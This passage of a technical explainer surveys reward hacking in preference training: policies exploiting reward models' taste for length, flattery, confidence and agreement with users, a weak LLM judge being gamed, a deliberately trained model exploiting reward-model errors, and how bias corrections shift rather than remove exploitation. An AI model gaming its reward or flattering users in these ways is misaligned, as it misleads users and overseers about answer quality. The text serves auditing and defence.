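Length is the oldest and best-documented case. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that training language models on human preferences made their answers longer, and that the extra length could inflate their benchmark scores. The preferred responses in the training data also tended to be longer. Lamparth and colleagues' review of earlier work cites other researchers who found that training strongly amplified a slight tendency of this kind in the data.

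One result in that review shows that the measured correlation between reward and length can depend strongly on which responses are used. Park and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, although the policy's probabilities still imply a reward for every response. This implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the training comparisons, but substantially on responses that the trained policy wrote itself. Adding a length penalty to the training made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's own responses in 11 of 12 settings.

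Policies also exploit LLM judges. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on the verdicts of a weak judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. Lamparth and colleagues report that a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The policy had learned that the weak judge would accept an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or mentioned a topic only vaguely.

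Training a policy to exploit one flaw in a reward model can make it exploit others. The same review describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for either length or flattery became both wordier and more flattering. An auditor who sees a policy growing wordier should therefore check for flattery too.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. They gave it documents describing 52 such errors, trained it to exploit 47, and held back the other 5 to test whether the behaviour would spread, which it did. This suggests that a policy can act on a criterion it has only read about. Because the researchers induced the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

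### Removing a direction from the reward model

When an auditor finds a gameable criterion, the developer can try to remove it from the scorer. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining. They collect pairs of responses that differ in one property, such as length, and average the reward model's final states for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. They then remove the part of every state $h$ that lies along $p$. If $w$ holds the weights of the reward head, the corrected score is

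$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

The result of removing a direction depends on whether it contains anything besides the unwanted feature. In the earlier small reward model with weights $w=(2,1)$, a unit of "direct answer", $(1,0)$, earns 2 points and a unit of "compliment", $(0,1)$, earns 1. If the developer correctly estimates the compliment direction as $(0,1)$, removing it reduces the reward for compliments to zero and leaves direct answers at 2 points. But if the example pairs also differed in directness, the estimate might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing that direction cuts the reward for a direct answer to 0.8 points and turns the reward for a compliment into a penalty of 0.6.

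Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. To test it on length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer before and after the correction.

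| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion (Qwen) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion (Llama) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it gave padded answers higher scores. The four newer models gave correct answers lower scores when they were wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to earlier corrections that went too far when developers tried to remove the original bias from the training data. The new correction narrowed the gap in every model, though only slightly in one of them.

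The correction looks less successful when measured by the correlation between score and length on the varied responses of RewardBench 2. It lowered that correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. An auditor relying on this measure would conclude that the correction had made the AllenAI model worse. The mathematics problems are the better test because they hold correctness fixed.

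The correction also worked for hedging, but with a side effect. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the average drop was close to zero. But when the four newer models identified the right answer, the share of cases in which they scored the plain version above the hedged one fell from at least 84% to between 55% and 77%. A policy trained on the corrected score would therefore have less incentive to sound certain, whether it is right or wrong.

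The models also scored the same answer differently depending on its position in a list of options. The correction reduced this effect in only some of the models.

The correction failed on agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models scored the user's answer higher 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction reduced this in many cases but also removed agreement that helped. On one collection of tasks, the larger Qwen-based Skywork model scored the user's wrong answer higher 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. When the user was right and the model would have been wrong alone, agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. As with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the small example, agreement and useful information about the answer overlap in the model's state, so subtracting one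 direction removes some of both.

Applying the length, position and hedging corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept any loss under five points, which is generous because five points is roughly the spread among the five leading models. They did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

### Corrections that work across prompts and fail within them

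Huang and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only scores and lengths. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over responses to many prompts, then subtracts the curve. The overall correlation between length and score disappears almost by construction. However, best-of-N and training algorithms that rank several answers to one prompt are affected only by score differences between responses to the same prompt.

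Four responses are enough to show what can go wrong. The original scores depend on the question and not at all on length:

| Question and answer | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question, shorter answer | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Simple question, longer answer | 200 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Hard question, shorter answer | 300 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Hard question, longer answer | 400 | 4 | 0.8 |

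Over all four responses, the score rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, because the hard question has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this trend removes the correlation between length and score across the table, but it creates a length bias within each question, where there was none before. The shorter answer now leads by 0.8 points, and best-of-N, which compares answers to the same question, would choose it every time.

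Lamparth and colleagues found something similar in real reward models. They generated 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward models, and applied two corrections: Huang's and removing a length direction. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Huang's correction lowered the average size of the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the average correlation within a prompt for the original score and the two corrected ones.

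| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Mathematics: original | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8 billion) | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
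| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |

On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve left three of the four newer models with a stronger correlation with length than before, but in favour of short answers. On the mathematics problems, all four ended with a stronger correlation in favour of long ones. The correction therefore left a new dependence on length that varied in direction with the kind of prompt and was not visible in the overall correlation.

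Huang's correction had little effect on the selected responses. In length-adjusted comparisons, responses chosen with it beat those chosen without it 48.2% to 51.2% of the time. Mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the AllenAI model and by at most 0.6 points for the others. Removing a direction did better on four of the five models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but its 46.2% win rate on the AllenAI model was the worst in the experiment. Lamparth and Fein developed the direction method and ran Huang's correction at a single strength without tuning it for each model, so an independent comparison would be useful.

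### A length penalty with side effects

Best-of-N only chooses among responses that a policy already writes. To see what happens when the policy changes, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Llama-based Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens in the response. They trained four copies for each penalty, and the table shows their averages.

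| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall. A developer who checked only those two results would have approved the penalty. But with the larger penalty, the policy gave many more wrong answers to open factual questions and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. How often it agreed with users who challenged a correct answer didn't clearly change.

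Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where training stops exploiting one criterion and exploits a related one instead. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and to reward models' existing preference for confident answers. Fein and colleagues' measurements support the second part, since hedging lowered this same reward model's accuracy by 27 points. But nobody tested whether the trained policy earned its higher scores through confidence. Stated confidence also rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so the fall in accuracy may have another cause.

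Both penalties also overcorrected, making responses shorter than the untrained model's. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the set-up cut them off at 256 tokens. The experiment is good evidence that a crude length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a penalty that matches the size of the bias. It also covers only one policy and one reward model.

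A simple model shows how such side effects arise. Suppose that length, confidence and accuracy are measured in standard deviations and are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses. The score gives $a$ points for each unit of length and some points for each of the other two. If the developer removes the reward for length, the averages in the trained policy change by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{a\,\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{a\,\rho_{LA}}{\beta},$$

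where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LA}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with accuracy. Take $a=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. If this policy's longer answers are less confident ($\rho_{LC}=-0.4$) and more accurate ($\rho_{LA}=0.3$), the correction raises confidence by 0.2 and lowers accuracy by 0.15. In another policy, longer answers might be no less confident and somewhat less accurate ($\rho_{LA}=-0.3$). The same correction to the same reward model would then raise accuracy by 0.15 and leave confidence alone.

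The correlations are properties of the starting policy, so a fixed set of audit responses can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for which every statistic of the audit data is identical, including statistics that use the true quality of each response. After the same correction, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, one improves but picks up another bias, one exchanges one bias for another without improving, and one gets worse.

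Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often audits mislead in practice. Audits are still somewhat informative. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label error. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N worked and 0.61 with how well policy training worked. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models and found that the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, though the policies' average results were within 1.2 points of each other.

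### Changes in the scale of the score

A correction can also change how far apart the scores are. In the formula for the trained policy, the score appears only as $r/\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the penalty for drifting. Halving the scores doesn't change their ranking or the results of any benchmark that counts correct choices.

In one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues corrected, removing the hedging direction reduced the average difference between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the Skywork models. At the same $\beta$, training on the corrected score would favour the better response only about a quarter as strongly. The policy might then exploit the scorer less just because it had learned less from the scores. A developer can guard against this by rescaling the corrected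 scores to their original spread before comparing the two policies.

### Directions that training rebuilds

Fein and colleagues kept the reward model's weights fixed in their experiments, so the model couldn't adapt to the removal of a direction, as a model still in training can. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They penalised the network for using the direction that represented the background. The network's accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings rose, but its representation of the background moved to a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction at regular intervals kept the penalty on the background as its representation moved.

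When methods erased the direction at a middle layer, information about the background survived in a form that was harder to detect. With one of these methods, a linear detector refitted after training scored only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but a more flexible detector scored above 0.98. Later layers then turned the information back into a form that a linear detector could pick up.

These results come from an image classifier, and a reward model might behave differently. But they suggest that developers who build a penalty into a reward model's training, or retrain the model after each round of corrections, should not treat a low reading on the original detector as proof that the criterion has gone. The auditor should also estimate the direction again and test the model with edited responses.

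### Repeating the audit on optimised responses

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to show that the bias had gone and had not moved elsewhere. Twelve did show better results after optimisation, but without tracking enough other biases. The missing test is not complicated:

1. Take the policy that the developer intends to train, and sample many responses to each of a few hundred new prompts.
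2. Select the best response to each prompt with the original score and again with the corrected score, or run a short training with each. Give both scores the same spread first.
3. Compare the two sets of responses on the corrected property and on others that might replace it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and flattery.
4. Measure quality with something that the scorer didn't influence, such as questions with known answers or human votes.
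5. Repeat the test with a second policy from a different family.

If quality falls after the full correction, the developer can try subtracting only part of the bias. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the property probably carried real information about quality, as agreement with the user does, and subtraction is the wrong remedy.

The selected responses are also a good place to look for criteria that the first audit missed. A phrase that occurs in only 1% of a policy's responses but always earns the top score will appear in 47% of the responses that best-of-64 selects. Rerunning the attribution or the automated search on these responses takes little work and covers the criteria that this policy is most likely to exploit.

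However, the test can detect a replacement only among the properties that someone measures. Best-of-64 also reaches only responses that the starting policy writes fairly often, whereas a long training run can gradually move the policy towards responses it would hardly ever have written at the start. A developer planning such a run would need to repeat the comparison on checkpoints saved along the way.
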